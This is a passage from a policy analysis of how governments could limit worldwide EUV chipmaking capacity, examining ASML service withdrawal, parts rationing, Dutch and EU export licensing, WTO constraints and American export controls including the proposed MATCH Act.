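A government could get a more predictable reduction by limiting parts while ASML's engineers stayed at work. If droplet generators lasted as long as they did in 2019, 385 machines running continuously would use about 400 of them a month. If ASML sent only 200 a month, fabs would have to cut their EUV hours roughly in half once their stocks ran out. The government could raise the limit if phone and car makers ran short of chips, or lower it if AI chip output kept growing.

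A ration would have to allow for parts already in stock and for generators that last longer than expected, since chipmakers would have a strong incentive to extend the life of each one. ASML has good data for setting the ration. At the data science conference PyData Eindhoven (2022), its staff presented software that predicts which maintenance its machines will need in the next three months. A government could use the same forecasts to estimate how many parts a given level of output requires.

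Rationing would be slower than a complete withdrawal, but it would carry less risk of an uncontrolled collapse. It would also keep ASML's engineers and software in the fabs, where they are governments' best independent source on how many wafers the machines expose. Without that source, a limit on exposures would be much harder to enforce.

The mildest option is to maintain the machines but refuse upgrades. ASML already works this way in China, where it is allowed to do basic maintenance on advanced DUV scanners but not to improve their performance beyond narrow limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. Refusing EUV upgrades worldwide while also halting new machines would keep capacity level but not reduce it.

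Chinese fabs have partly got around the restriction. People familiar with the matter said the fabs had improved the performance of their older ASML scanners themselves, according to OODA Loop's *China boosts AI chip output by upgrading older ASML machines*. Owners of EUV machines could probably make some similar improvements, for example by using better photoresists, but a stronger light source would be much harder to build without ASML.

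### Would customers learn to do without ASML?

ASML opposes a proposed American ban on servicing its machines in China (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). Its main argument is that customers would learn to do the work themselves. Fouquet compared export controls to putting someone in a desert, where cutting off their food will lead them to plant a garden. Service also gives ASML influence over machines it has already sold, which it would lose if it withdrew, according to 快科技's *ASML总裁急了* (2026). Dassen has said that the American bill would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, ASML has also wanted to keep doing the maintenance so that sensitive information doesn't leak to the Chinese companies that would take over the work.

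ASML has a lot of money at stake. Bank of America estimated that a full ban on selling and servicing DUV immersion scanners in China would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent, according to 虎嗅网. But there is some evidence that the company is right. According to 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), Chinese fabs are already building up their own maintenance faster, even though the ban is only under discussion. If a government spent a year discussing the withdrawal of EUV service before acting, fabs in Taiwan and South Korea would probably do the same.

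Fouquet's prediction that someone else would step in at once does not apply to EUV. Nikon, Canon and several Chinese companies know how to repair DUV scanners, and there is a market for used parts. No other company sells EUV machines, and analysts at the bank UBS don't expect a viable Chinese alternative within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Because of this difference, ASML's two public positions in 2026 could both be true, though both also suited the company. In June it argued that nobody could easily run an EUV machine without its knowledge, and in November that others would quickly take over its DUV machines.

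Over several years, though, the argument that a cutoff would push chipmakers to replace ASML's tools is stronger for a worldwide withdrawal than for one limited to China. CNAS responds that China decided long ago to replace foreign chipmaking tools, so a service ban would not change its aims. The ban would instead force China to divide its few expert lithography engineers between repairing old machines and developing new ones. TSMC, Samsung and Intel, by contrast, helped pay for EUV's development in 2012 and have relied on ASML ever since. A withdrawal would give them a strong reason to stop relying on it, and they have far more experience with EUV than any Chinese company, though the same shortage of engineers would slow them down.

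Fabs that maintained their own machines would learn a good deal about ASML's technology. Their technicians would have to open modules that ASML now repairs itself, measure the parts and ask other firms to copy them. Those firms could later use the knowledge to compete with ASML. But copying a worn part is much easier than building a whole machine, and nobody could copy Zeiss's mirrors quickly. Self-maintenance would therefore do little to restore output in the first year, though it could seriously weaken a ten-year limit.

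### A likely range

If ASML withdrew all support without warning, half of the world's EUV capacity would probably be gone after two months to a year. It would take about two months if fabs have few spare droplet generators, or if their technicians can't repair a fifth of the faults they face. It would take about a year if fabs have some spares and successfully strip stopped machines for parts. With a year's warning, chipmakers could stockpile parts and train staff, and the same loss might take two years or more. A few machines could run for much longer on parts from the others.

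If AI chips use a third of capacity now, their output could stay at today's level until about two-thirds of capacity was gone. If fabs lost a constant percentage of their remaining capacity each month, that would take about 1.6 times as long as losing half, or between three and nineteen months. Falling yields would shorten this time, and wafers already in production would lengthen it.

Four kinds of data would narrow the range a good deal: how many spares of each part the fabs and nearby depots hold, how long today's droplet generators last, how many faults chipmakers' technicians now repair without ASML's help, and which faults they can't. ASML and its customers have all of this data but don't publish it. If the United States ends DUV service in China, the scanners there will provide the first large test of Fouquet's prediction, though only for DUV.

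A direct trial would be better, in which a chipmaker runs 20 EUV machines for three months using only its own technicians and the spares it had at the start. If the technicians could repair 99 percent of faults, about one machine should be out of action at the end. At 95 percent, five or six machines would be out, and at 80 percent, about fifteen.

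## What Dutch export licensing can and cannot do

ASML has no reason to stop supplying its best customers, so a government would have to force it to. The Dutch government is the obvious candidate because ASML assembles its EUV machines in Veldhoven. The government can already block exports of these machines and their specially designed spare parts to Taiwan or South Korea. It has much less control over shipments to the United States, repair work, and machines inside the European Union. No Dutch or EU rule limits the total number of machines ASML may sell.

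### Three layers of rules

The first layer is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that keeps a common list of weapons and dual-use items, meaning goods, software and know-how with both civil and military uses. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Russia are members, but Taiwan and China are not. The list has long included lithography machines that use light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, which covers EUV. Each member, rather than Wassenaar itself, issues licences and decides which exports to allow. Under the founding text, the arrangement is not to impede genuine civil trade. Additions to the list need every member's consent, and Russia has vetoed them since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*.

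The second layer is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which is binding law. Anyone who exports an item listed in its Annex I from the EU needs an authorisation, whatever the destination. Sending software or technical know-how abroad by email or telephone counts as an export. Annex I covers EUV scanners, components specially designed for them and the software that runs them. Ordinary pumps and cables don't need a licence unless another entry covers them.

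The EU bypassed the Russian veto in 2025. Its member states accepted further commitments of their own that May (European Commission, 2025), and the Commission then used these to extend Annex I. A further update in November 2026 added equipment for EUV lithography and EUV masks, according to AEB's *Check your material master*. EUV scanners already needed a licence, so the new entries probably cover other equipment that fabs use with them.

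The third layer is national. Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state require licences for unlisted items on public security grounds. The Netherlands did so in June 2023 with the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), an order published in the government gazette, the Staatscourant. The order covered the best DUV immersion scanners, the pellicles that protect EUV masks, and some other chipmaking equipment.

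The order used the Rayleigh criterion, with k₁ fixed at 0.25, to cover scanners that could print features of 45 nanometres or less. For an immersion scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.35, the formula gives 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or 36 nanometres. The international list used a k₁ of 0.35, which gives 50 nanometres, so it left the same machine out. To need a licence under the order, a scanner also had to align a new pattern with an existing one to within 1.50 nanometres.

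In September 2024 the government raised that limit to 2.40 nanometres, which extended the licence requirement to the NXT:1980i, the model that makes up most of China's immersion fleet. From April 2025 it also required licences for more measuring and inspection equipment. Most of the original Dutch entries moved to Annex I in November 2025, and the *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) sets out what stayed on the national list.

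| Item | Where the rule is | When an exporter needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners, their special components and operating software | Annex I | For every destination outside the EU |
| Immersion scanners with an alignment error up to 1.50 nm | Annex I | For every destination outside the EU |
| Immersion scanners with an error of 1.50–2.40 nm, with their special parts, software and know-how | Dutch list | For every destination outside the EU |
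| Equipment that makes immersion scanners at least 1% faster | Dutch list | For every destination outside the EU |
| Repair work, training and advice | Article 8 of the regulation | Mainly for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo |

ASML could not avoid the Dutch list by exporting from a neighbouring country. The Commission publishes the national lists, and other member states can then require a licence for a listed item if they see a security risk (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*).

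### Who decides, and for which countries

The country where an exporter is established decides on its licences. The Dutch foreign ministry therefore decides on ASML's, though the company applies through Customs. ASML must name the final destination, the recipient and the end user, and Customs can ask for the sales contract and a statement of what the buyer will do with the machine. An individual licence covers one end user, while a global one can cover several users and countries. ASML can also submit a trial application, according to the form from the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority. When the government introduced the 2023 order, it expected only about 20 applications a year.

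Dutch export licences normally last up to two years. If the Dutch government stopped renewing ASML's licences for Taiwan and South Korea, and their expiry dates were evenly spread, half would expire within a year and all within two. The government can also suspend or revoke a licence early.

Exports to some friendly countries need no individual decision. A general EU authorisation called EU001 lets any exporter ship to the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and Iceland. It covers everything in Annex I except a short list of especially sensitive items, which probably does not include lithography machines. ASML would only have to cite EU001 on its customs declaration and notify the Dutch authorities the first time it used the authorisation.

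No general export authorisation allows ASML to ship scanners to Taiwan. General authorisation EU002 includes South Korea as a destination but does not cover chipmaking equipment. ASML therefore needs individual or global licences to export scanners to both countries. It also needs them for Israel, where Intel has a fab.

The EU003 exemption, which covers items returning from repair, applies to South Korea. ASML can send a repaired module back to a Korean fab without a new licence if the module gains no new functions and the Dutch government licensed its original export less than five years earlier. The exemption ends if the government suspends or revokes the original licence. Taiwan has no such exemption, so repaired modules need a licence to leave the EU for a Taiwanese fab, though one global licence can cover many of them.

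An odd result of the November 2025 changes is that ASML needs an individual or global licence to send an older immersion scanner to Arizona, but probably not to send an EUV machine there. This is because EU001 covers only Annex I, and the only general authorisation the Netherlands has issued itself is for information security products, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026).

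### How the government has used its powers

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly the chipmaker SMIC. American officials lobbied against the sale. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the licence had expired in mid-2019, before ASML shipped the machine, and that the government had not renewed it. The government therefore stopped the sale without passing a ban or publishing a refusal.

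Under the 2023 order, the Dutch government can also revoke a licence that is still valid whenever national foreign and security policy gives reason to. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the government had partly revoked its licence to ship two newer immersion models to China.

The 2024 servicing dispute was again about licences due to expire. In August Prime Minister Dick Schoof said the government would take ASML's economic interests into account in its decision. In September the government extended its order to the NXT:1980i and its special parts and software. Fabs with those scanners then depended on Dutch licences for much of what ASML's engineers needed, though the engineers' labour needed no licence. ASML was able to continue basic maintenance.

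The Netherlands controls upgrades for those scanners more tightly. Since at least November 2025, the Dutch list has included any equipment that raises an immersion scanner's output by 1 percent or more over any period. For a scanner rated at 275 wafers an hour, the threshold is less than three extra wafers an hour. A government that wanted to stop EUV upgrades worldwide could copy this definition.

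In December 2025 the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur reported that ASML had supplied parts to a Chinese research institute with military ties. ASML replied that it complies with all export rules. The report does not prove that licensing failed, because parts for older scanners may be on neither list. ASML needs a licence for unlisted parts only if the government warns it of a military use, or if ASML knows of one and the government decides to require a licence. The institute's military ties also don't show how it used a particular part. Unlisted parts can otherwise leave the Netherlands without a licence, so a government that wanted to ration parts worldwide would need a longer list.

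### Could the government use licences as a quota?

Each of these decisions applied to a particular country or user. The government has never used licensing to hold down total supply to friendly countries, and has said it wants to avoid that effect. When it published the 2023 order, the minister said she had aimed to act "without causing unnecessary disruption to the global manufacture of chips" (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). The government described the policy as country-neutral, though the Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that in practice it was mainly about China.

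Licences can still limit quantities. The EU regulation refers to global authorisations with "quantitative limitations". The ministry could in principle license 20 scanners for TSMC over two years, or a fixed number of droplet generators a month for all Taiwanese fabs. It could then create an unofficial quota by keeping the total quantity licensed below a ceiling.

TSMC and Samsung could get around such a quota by redirecting machines to their fabs in the United States. South Korea and Taiwan together took 68 percent of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2026. At that share, they would get about 58 of the 85 EUV machines planned for 2027. To hold world shipments at 65, the ministry would have to refuse 20 of those 58, about a third. If the companies redirected those 20 to the United States under EU001, world shipments would still be 85. Finding cleanroom space there would take time,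 so the quota might work for a year or two.

The ministry would also need a lawful reason for each refusal. Article 15 requires it to consider "all relevant considerations", including foreign and security policy, the intended end use and the risk that an item ends up elsewhere. The explanatory note to the 2023 order mainly discusses weapons, but adds that uncontrolled exports could have other significant long-term effects on the security of the Netherlands and its allies. Both texts are broad, so a minister who believed that rapid growth in computing power endangered everyone could argue that they cover this danger.

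A weak point in the argument is that the same note justifies licensing by the need to check who will use a machine and for what. Under a quota, the ministry would refuse machines to TSMC even though it had no objection to TSMC or its products. It would have to show that one more scanner adds to the danger no matter who owns it.

A court would probably ask whether a quota would work and whether a milder measure would be enough. The government would have trouble with both. Even a complete halt in 2027 might bring a shortage of AI chips forward by only about a year, because AI companies could outbid other buyers. Critics could propose licensing large data centres instead, which would not restrict phone chips. The government could reply that one company makes all the EUV machines and that they are easy to count, whereas data centres are spread across many countries outside its control.

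### EU trade powers, WTO rules and the courts

Trade policy belongs to the EU, so the Netherlands can restrict exports only where EU law permits it. The general EU regulation on exports, 2015/479, leaves exports unrestricted by default, but its Article 10 lets a member state impose quantitative restrictions on grounds that include public security and the protection of human life. Article 10 is the best existing basis for a national quota. The minister could not add a quota on EUV scanners to the Dutch chip equipment order, because that order may cover only items outside Annex I of the EU dual-use regulation, and the scanners are listed there.

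The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "public security" broadly. In 1995, in a case about a German company's export of a furnace to Libya, it accepted that the term covers a serious risk to foreign relations or to the peaceful coexistence of nations. But that case concerned a suspect destination, and the Court has yet to rule on a limit that applies equally to friendly countries such as Japan.

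The EU itself can also restrict exports to prevent a critical shortage of essential goods. The Commission used this power for protective equipment in 2020 and for Covid vaccines in 2021. The power is poorly suited to a quota on EUV machines, which would deliberately create a shortage.

The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) are a further obstacle. Article XI of its main agreement on goods, the GATT, forbids export quotas, including those that a government applies through licences. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States are all members and could complain. The Netherlands and the EU would then have to rely on an exception:

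- Article XXI allows restrictions for essential security interests, mainly on military supplies or in a war or other "emergency in international relations". In 2022 a WTO panel rejected this defence for American tariffs on steel and aluminium. Tension over excess steel was not such an emergency, and a quota on chip machines for friendly countries would probably meet the same answer.
- Article XX allows measures necessary to protect human life. This fits the worry about AI better, but the EU would have to produce evidence of the danger and show that no less restrictive measure would do. It would also have to avoid arbitrary discrimination. A quota that exempted fabs inside the EU would be much harder to defend.

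A WTO case would be slow, and the WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear appeals since the end of 2019. A quota could therefore stay in force for years while governments argued about it, though those opposed to it might retaliate long before a ruling. If all the main chipmaking countries agreed to the quota, nobody would have a reason to bring a case.

ASML could challenge a refused licence sooner in the Dutch courts. Judges would probably leave the estimate of AI's dangers to the minister, but check whether the law allowed a refusal based on total supply and whether the minister had explained it properly. A recent case about fighter jets suggests this approach. In February 2024 an appeal court in The Hague ordered the state to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel. In October 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the government, not the judges, had to weigh the risks, but it made the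 government reassess the licence within six weeks. In an ASML case, Dutch judges could also refer questions to the Court of Justice, which usually takes more than a year to answer.

If the EU imposed the quota, ASML could probably challenge it directly in the EU courts, because ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines.

### Parts, engineers and machines beyond the licence

Dutch licensing applies when an item leaves the EU. A spare collector in a Taiwanese depot has already left, so ASML can install it without a Dutch licence. EU brokering rules cover some deals between two foreign countries, but for Annex I items they apply only to the same weapons and military uses as the repair rules. ASML could therefore also move a part from Singapore to Taiwan without a Dutch licence. A government could reduce this problem by attaching conditions to new licences, such as requiring monthly reports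 on depot stocks. For parts already abroad, it would need ASML's cooperation or local law.

Other parts never pass through the Netherlands. If ASML's subsidiary in San Diego sends light-source components straight to South Korea, American law applies. TRUMPF is based in Germany, so the German authorities decide whether it can export the lasers and parts it sells under its own contracts. Germany also has a general authorisation for some spare parts. A Dutch ration would therefore need at least German and American help.

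The regulation restricts engineers' work even less. It defines technical assistance broadly, to include repairs, maintenance, training and advice by telephone. The definition covers a Dutch resident who repairs a scanner in Taiwan and an expert in Veldhoven who gives advice by video, but probably not a Taiwanese engineer employed by ASML's local subsidiary. The difference hardly matters at present, because repairing a scanner for TSMC involves neither a weapon nor the army of an embargoed country, and so needs no licence. The regulation also exempts assistance to the United States and Japan, as well as the minimum work needed to install, maintain or repair a machine that the government has licensed.

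The government can still obstruct this work by refusing licences for new diagnostic software and specially designed parts, which need them for export to Taiwan and South Korea. A local engineer could then continue only with the software, manuals and spares already there. Dutch licensing alone would therefore cause a slower decline than a complete withdrawal of ASML's support.

Dutch export licensing also has a gap for machines that stay inside the EU. ASML can deliver a scanner to Intel in Ireland without an export licence. The Netherlands can require a licence for a transfer to another member state only in individual cases, when the item is known to be going on to a country outside the EU. Ireland's EUV fleet is small, but if a limit covered only exports, chipmakers would have a strong reason to build in Europe. The gap would grow only as fast as they could build new fabs.

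### The legislation a quota would need

The Commission can take EUV equipment out of EU001 without a new law, and the Dutch ministry would then have to license exports to each user in the United States and Japan as well. Parliament and the member states normally have two months to object. In an urgent case, the Commission can also remove a country from EU001 immediately.

A lasting quota would need a new EU regulation, which the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states would have to pass. It would have to do several things that the present rules don't:

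- set a yearly ceiling, preferably in rated wafers an hour, that counts new machines and upgrades;
- cover deliveries inside the EU;
- require licences for repair work and remote help even when the customer is civilian;
- make ASML report its foreign stocks of parts and account for what its subsidiaries do with them;
- divide the ceiling among chipmakers.

The last of these would be contentious. If the EU divided the ceiling according to past purchases, TSMC and Samsung would keep their lead and Terafab would get nothing. It could instead auction the permits, and the money chipmakers would pay for scarce machines would then go to the public.

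The Netherlands could pass its own law under Article 10 of the export regulation, but that law would cover only exports and would face a challenge under EU law. The government's existing emergency powers are not suited to imposing a quota. In September 2025 it used the 1952 Goods Availability Act to take control of major decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia, but that act is meant to keep essential goods available, and a quota would make them scarcer.

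An EU regulation would also be slower than a Dutch order. The Dutch government published its first chip equipment order two months before it took effect, and brought in the September 2024 extension a day after publication. An EU regulation usually takes more than a year, and 85 new EUV machines could leave Veldhoven in 2027 while the EU institutions negotiated. The ministry could delay licences for Taiwan and South Korea in the meantime, and the Commission could close the American route, but ASML would probably challenge both measures in court.

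ASML could also claim compensation. Selling 20 fewer machines a year, at about €230 million each, would reduce its annual sales by €4.6 billion. Taiwan and South Korea would lose planned growth in one of their most important industries. They supply most of Europe's advanced chips and could retaliate by sending it fewer.

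## American control over Dutch machines

An EU regulation limiting EUV machines would take more than a year to pass. The US Commerce Department could restrict them much faster, although ASML builds them in the Netherlands. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department writes rules for American goods and for many foreign goods with an American element. A rule can take effect the day the department publishes it. The act also exempts such rules from the usual public consultation and from most court review.

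### How American law reaches an EUV scanner

American parts remain under American jurisdiction anywhere in the world. When ASML's subsidiary sends a light-source module from San Diego to Veldhoven, the Commerce Department can require a licence for it. If ASML then stores the module in Taiwan as a spare, the department can still forbid the company to install it in a particular fab. The same applies to the modules ASML makes in Wilton, Connecticut.

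A finished scanner is a Dutch product, so American law needs a further reason to cover it. One is the share of its value that comes from American parts:

American share = value of controlled American parts ÷ value of the machine

If American parts make up more than a certain share of a machine's value, called the de minimis threshold, the whole machine falls under American rules. The threshold is normally 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few embargoed countries such as Iran. A part counts only if it would itself need an American licence for the machine's destination, so the share can be lower for a machine going to Taiwan than for the same machine going to China. For a €230 million machine, 25 percent is €57.5 million. If the American parts that count were worth €40 million, the share would be 17 percent and the machine would stay outside the rules.

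American officials tried to stop the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2018 and 2019. Reuters reported in January 2020 that a Commerce Department audit during that effort found that controlled American parts made up less than 25 percent of the machine. Because the audit counted only controlled parts, it doesn't prove that ASML broke its earlier promise to buy 55 percent of its EUV components in the United States.

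The department can also change the threshold. In October 2023 it set the threshold at zero for two ASML immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, if they were going to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. A single controlled American part was then enough to require an American licence. The Dutch government adopted a matching licence requirement in September 2024, the South China Morning Post reported. The American rule does not apply when the exporting country controls the machine itself, so ASML now seeks those licences from the Dutch government.

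The foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods that depend on American technology, even if they contain no American parts. It applies to goods made directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment comes from such technology. Some versions also cover goods that contain a chip made with American tools. Nearly every modern chip factory uses tools from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, so an EUV scanner almost certainly contains such chips. In 2020 the Commerce Department used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, although TSMC made them in Taiwan.

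Each version of the rule applies to specified destinations or buyers. In December 2024 Commerce extended the rule to chipmaking equipment bound for China, but exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries.

Since October 2022, American law has also required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping Chinese fabs make advanced chips. ASML at first told its American employees to stop serving those fabs. A year later, the Commerce Department exempted individuals working for companies headquartered in allied countries. Extending the restriction to Taiwan or South Korea might require a new law, because Congress tied this power to purposes such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military or intelligence services.

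| Rule | Why it could cover an EUV scanner | Why ASML can still supply Taiwan and South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| American parts | The light source comes from San Diego | Commerce lets ASML use the parts in machines for these countries |
| De minimis threshold | Controlled American parts may exceed the threshold | The audit reportedly put them below 25% |
| Foreign direct product rule | It contains chips made with American tools | The equipment rule is aimed at China and exempts Dutch exports |
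| Limits on American people | Some of ASML's engineers are American | The limits apply to fabs in China and a few other countries |

The last column shows choices that Washington has made, most of which it could reverse by changing a regulation.

ASML would have little choice but to comply. It can't finish an EUV machine without the San Diego light source, and many of its DUV scanners use lasers from the same subsidiary. When Commerce banned the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American goods in April 2018, ZTE stopped its main operations within a month. The ban ended in July, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion.

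The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. In 2018 the EU extended it to the sanctions on Iran, but most large European companies left Iran anyway to protect their American business. ASML would risk losing essential parts as well as customers if it defied American export controls.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress proposed using these powers on a fixed timetable. The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would push allies to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. It would also apply to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

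The bill covers any chipmaking machine or component that none of these countries makes in high volume and to the standard of the market leader. Its list of covered equipment must include everything that already needs an American licence for export to any of them, such as EUV equipment. It must also include every DUV immersion scanner, which would go further than the Dutch rules, since those leave out scanners with an alignment error above 2.40 nanometres.

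The bill would bar sales and servicing of this equipment throughout the listed countries. For certain fabs, it would also bar any item that American rules can cover, even if a Chinese company makes an equivalent. These fabs include plants in the listed countries that make advanced chips, and every plant of several Chinese companies, among them SMIC, Huawei and YMTC, whatever the plant makes. The bill exempts existing fabs in China that belong to foreign companies such as Samsung.

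The House bill sets this timetable:

| Time after the bill becomes law | What the US government must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Start talks with allies |
| 60 days | List the equipment and fabs that the law covers |
| 90 days | Tell Congress which allies have not adopted the controls |
| 150 days | Certify that all allies have aligned, or extend American controls to those that have not |
| Up to 240 days | Meet the same deadline, if it has granted the single extension of up to 90 days |
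| 5 years | Nothing further, because the act expires |

If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the Netherlands would have until late May 2027 to align, or until late August with the full extension. To grant the extension, the administration would have to certify that the allies concerned were taking concrete steps and that it had acted against stockpiling in the meantime.

If the Netherlands did not align with American export controls, the Commerce Department would have two ways to control ASML's machines. It could claim jurisdiction over them directly, using a de minimis threshold of zero and a presumption that the chips inside depend on American technology. It could also restrict what ASML does with American components, for example by licensing the light-source modules made in San Diego on condition that ASML sends none of the finished machines to China.

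The bill treats servicing just as strictly. Commerce would require a licence for any work on these machines in the listed countries, except in the exempt foreign-owned fabs, and would refuse to grant one. Servicing includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, in person or remotely. EU law rarely requires a licence for repairs to a civilian customer's machine, so the bill would greatly extend control over ASML's engineers.

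The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April, has the same 150-day deadline and 90-day extension but no expiry date. It also defines high volume more precisely. A type of machine would fall outside the controls only if the restricted countries made enough to meet 75 percent of their own demand and chipmakers elsewhere would be as willing to use it as the market leader's machine. The Senate bill puts more weight on incentives for allies and describes a diplomatic agreement as the best and most sustainable way to align controls.

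Germany would have to align as well. Both bills count components as equipment, so a country that makes essential parts for EUV machines is an "allied supplier country" even if it doesn't make complete machines.

### The dispute between Washington and The Hague

The sponsors mainly argue that gaps between countries' rules let China buy from one ally what another refuses to sell. Both bills also present common controls as fairer to American toolmakers. The Commerce Department had complained about these gaps before. Under-secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that other countries must not undermine American controls by "backfilling", and threatened to act alone, as van Gerven (2025) reported in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*.

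The Dutch government objects mainly to American law applying outside the United States. It told Congress and the administration so in the spring, according to the South China Morning Post. In November a foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners", according to The Next Web's *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act* (2026). Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to".

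The Netherlands also has an economic interest. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, and IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The Dutch government already bars exports of EUV machines to China and requires export licenses for many immersion scanners, so much of the dispute is about who decides on the rest.

Another objection is that ending maintenance could interrupt the supply of ordinary chips. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, compares this risk to the Nexperia dispute of 2025, when China blocked exports of the company's chips and carmakers faced shortages within weeks. The House bill would create this risk because it would also end servicing of immersion scanners at Chinese plants that make no advanced chips. But shortages would probably take longer to appear than in the Nexperia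 dispute, because scanners without service would fail gradually, while the Nexperia ban stopped finished chips at the border.

The Netherlands opposed the bill while moving closer to the United States on chip policy. On 23 June 2026 Sjoerdsma signed a declaration in Washington joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains to reduce reliance on China. The European Commission joined the same day. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia were already members. *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma also discussed the bill with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, during the visit. The Dutch cabinet hoped that being seen as a reliable partner would help persuade Congress that the existing restrictions were enough.

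Pax Silica includes several of the governments whose support a worldwide limit would need, so it could be a place to negotiate one. But its purpose is to secure the supply of chips, and a limit would make them scarcer.

The MATCH Act had not become law by 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, and it had gained 28 co-sponsors (19 Republicans and nine Democrats), according to the American Institute of Physics' policy news page *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). It had ten when Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it. The Next Web reported that support grew further in November, after press reports linked Nvidia's former chief executive to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China.

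Supporters of the MATCH Act now want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress was due to take up in December. The House passed its version on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The two chambers have to agree on one text, and their negotiators could add the MATCH Act or change its terms. If the Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

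The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act intensified as the vote approached. On 26 November, Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026) reported that the lower house of parliament had asked Congress not to pass the bill in its present form. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reported that members of parliament then wrote to American lawmakers, saying the bill could weaken the technological lead it was meant to protect. Prime Minister Rob Jetten, appearing with President Macron in Paris, called the bill "extremely unwise". On 5 December, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that he would appeal to Congress directly.

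### How Washington could enforce a worldwide limit

The MATCH Act could not itself limit EUV machines worldwide. The House bill lets the secretary of state add countries only from an existing American list of countries under arms restrictions, which doesn't include Taiwan or South Korea. But Commerce could write a separate rule with the same definitions and apply it to every foreign destination. The Senate bill states that it would not reduce Commerce's existing powers.

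Such a rule would close several gaps in Dutch licensing. ASML needs no Dutch export licence to deliver a machine from the Netherlands to Intel in Ireland, but American law can cover that machine. It can also cover American spare parts already in Asian depots, and the resale of used machines that fall under its jurisdiction.

American export controls would not limit fabs in the United States, because machines shipped there are imports. Dutch licensing could cover those shipments if the European Commission removed EUV machines from EU001. The American and Dutch governments together could then limit fabs in both the United States and Europe.

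Washington could also limit the number of EUV machines built worldwide by rationing their light sources. Each machine needs one, so if Commerce licensed 65 sets of the modules made in San Diego each year, ASML could build about 65 machines, including those for American customers. Commerce would have to count spares separately, because ASML might otherwise assemble extra sources from replacement modules. Rationing for many years would encourage ASML to move module production out of the United States.

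The timing of a worldwide rule would matter as much as the legal power to impose it. If the rule copied the MATCH Act's timetable, ASML could ship about 35 machines during the first 150 days of 2027, at its planned rate of 85 a year. With the full extension, it could ship 56. To limit these shipments, Commerce would need to impose a temporary cap as soon as it announced the rule.

### A Dutch limit that Washington opposed

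If American fabs kept their recent 12 percent share of ASML's machine sales, they would receive about ten of the 85 EUV machines planned for 2027. The Dutch government might exempt those ten to avoid a dispute. But American companies such as Nvidia and Apple depend on TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, so a limit that applied only to Asian fabs would still harm American interests.

Washington's most obvious threat would be to withhold light sources, but doing so would make EUV machines even scarcer, which would help the Dutch government if its only aim were to reduce chip output. The threat would work by endangering the rest of ASML's business, including the many DUV scanners that need American lasers, and the Dutch jobs that depend on it.

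Washington could also bring issues unrelated to chips into negotiations. In the talks that led to the 2023 restrictions on immersion scanners, the US government made its support for Ukraine part of the bargaining, according to *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, an article from Bocconi University's Institute for European Policymaking.

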